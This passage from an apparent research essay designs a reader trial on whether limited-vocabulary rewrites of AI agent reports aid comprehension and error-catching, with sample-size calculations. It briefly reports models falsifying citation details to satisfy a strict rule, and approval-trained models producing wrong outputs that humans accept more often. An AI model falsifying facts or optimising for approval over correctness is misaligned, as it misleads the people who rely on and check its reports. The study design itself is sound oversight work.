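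A strict rule can also lead a model to falsify facts. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recommend only journal articles, on subjects where most of the famous papers had appeared at conferences. Without reasoning, the models broke the rule in 66 to 75 percent of their recommendations, mostly by naming real conference papers. With reasoning, they broke it in only 13 to 26 percent, but in another 11 to 13 percent they changed a real paper's details so that it looked like a journal article. The instructions did not let them report that they had run out of suitable articles. A model rewriting a report in Basic should therefore be allowed to mark any sentence it cannot express.

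Developers can also train a model to keep to a word list. Jeong and colleagues trained a small model that kept to the target vocabulary better than GPT-5.2 did. Nieminen (2025), in *Expert in the Loop*, trained another on maintenance documents from the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, and 68 percent of the time technical writers preferred its output to the untrained model's. But training may not stop simplification from changing the meaning. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model used far fewer unlisted words, but that stronger simplification probably took its texts further from the original meaning. Scientific texts were the hardest to keep accurate.

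Rewriting with an automatic check looks like the best choice for the trial. It starts from a complete report, and the researchers can add a defined term to the list whenever the fourth version needs one.

### Checking the meaning before the trial

In the example, the original gives no reason why more than 200 tests are missing. The free simplification and the reorganised version both add one with *because*, and only someone who reads the log can tell whether it is true. A specialist would need to compare every version with the original and the log. *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 paper from STEMG, the group that maintains the standard, likewise advises that people supervise AI writing, because automatic compliance checks vary in accuracy.

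Specialists could score errors using the scale from Google's trial. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, gave four points to a false statement, three to a serious distortion, two to a missing claim and one to a lost detail. The specialists would also catch vague substitutes for exact terms, as the editors did in Im and Färber's study.

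The specialists should correct every error they can within the version's own rules. If something can't reasonably be said with Ogden's list, they should leave the loss uncorrected, because it is an effect of the list. The comprehension questions should cover everything in the original so that the results reflect any such loss.

### Readers, tasks and scores

The lay readers should include many people who learned English as a foreign language. Ogden designed his list for them, and Google left out anyone who did not use English as a main language. The specialists would be people who do the kind of work in the reports, such as programmers and accountants.

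Guidroz and colleagues found in pilot studies that long texts turned the task into a search for the answer, and that many people typed answers too short to score. Short reports and multiple-choice questions avoid both problems. Researchers running the trial could write six questions for each report and give each reader one at random, so that the result would not depend on one or two sentences.

Each reader would judge ten reports, two of them with a planted error. The researchers would change a fact before writing the five versions, so that every version contained the same mistake. The agent's test count might be 430 in all five, for example, when the correct figure in the log is 218. Planting errors in half the reports would yield more data, but readers would soon become more suspicious than they are at work.

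After each report, the reader would accept the work or send it back. The researchers would record:

- whether the comprehension answer was right;
- whether the reader rejected a flawed report and pointed to the error;
- whether the reader rejected a correct report;
- the total time, including time spent on the log;
- how likely the reader thought the decision was to be right, from 50 to 100 percent.

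Rejections of correct reports matter because a reader can catch more errors by rejecting everything. Asking readers for their confidence as a percentage lets the researchers compare it with accuracy. If readers are 85 percent sure on average and right 70 percent of the time, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points. A small bonus for each correct decision would give readers a reason to look at the log.

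### How many readers

In Google's trial, simplification raised correct answers from 44.3 to 48.2 percent. Suppose the new trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large (its *power*), using the usual 5 percent limit for false alarms. If each reader answers one question, a standard formula gives the number needed for each version:

readers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

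Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and 0.84 from the 80 percent power:

7.85 × (0.2468 + 0.2497) ÷ 0.039² ≈ 2,560

Asking each reader ten questions reduces the number, though not to a tenth, because a good reader tends to get most of them right. Her tenth answer therefore adds less information than a new person's first. If the correlation between one reader's answers is 0.1, the calculation becomes:

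2,560 × (1 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 ≈ 490

More questions would help less and less. Even with hundreds each, the trial would need about 256 readers per version.

These sample sizes could be too low. Guidroz and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 6.3 points for the gain, and detecting a gain of 1.6 points would take about six times as many readers. The difference between a fixed list and free simplification may also be smaller than the difference between either one and the original. If it is half as large, the trial needs four times as many readers.

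Specialists are expensive to recruit. With 100 of them per version, the trial could detect only differences in comprehension of about nine points or more, but that would be enough to show whether the list makes the text much harder for them to understand.

### How many reports

The trial also needs many reports, because the gain may vary between texts as much as it did in Google's trial, and adding readers cannot make up for having too few reports.

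The table assumes that the true gain varies between reports with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is only a guess. It shows how many readers per version a trial would need to detect an average gain of 3.9 points, with ten questions each.

| Reports in the trial | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 50 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 1,010 |
| 200 | 660 |
| 400 | 560 |

Two hundred reports look like a sensible compromise. The trial would need 3,300 lay readers, fewer than Google recruited, and each reader would see ten of the reports. The specialists would have to check 800 rewritten versions, which would take 200 hours at 15 minutes each, or 400 hours if two people checked every version.

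Each reader would get one flawed report with the log and one without. With 660 readers per version, an analysis of only the flawed reports with a log could detect a difference of roughly eight percentage points in the share of errors caught. Allowing for differences between reports, the smallest detectable difference would be somewhat larger. That should still be enough to find an effect that matters, since training on human approval raised acceptance of wrong outputs by 18 to 24 points in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

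### What each result would mean

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Readers understand more and catch more errors with the fixed list than with free simplification | Limit the vocabulary |
| Reading grades or readers' own ratings put the versions in the wrong order | Test readers before trusting a list |
| The reorganised version does at least as well as either version limited to the list | Organisation and background knowledge matter most |
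| The log changes the number of errors caught far more than the wording does | Make explanations easy to check |

More than one of these could happen. The list might improve comprehension while the log exposed most of the errors, and a developer could then use both. If the fixed list did badly but the version with defined terms matched free simplification, the cause would be the missing terms. That result would not be a fair objection to Ogden's system, because he allowed for adding such terms.

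The most worrying result would be if plain wording helped readers score higher on comprehension and made them more confident, but they caught fewer errors. That would suggest plain wording encourages overreliance. If this happened only when readers had no log, plain wording could still be used as long as the log was included.

A tie between the fixed list and free simplification would count against the list, because keeping to it takes extra work and loses some meaning. Ogden's supporters could still object that ten reports are too few for readers to get used to a fixed vocabulary. To test this, the researchers could have a smaller group read reports every working day for a month, with each person always reading the same version, and see whether people reading the fixed-list version improve faster than the others.
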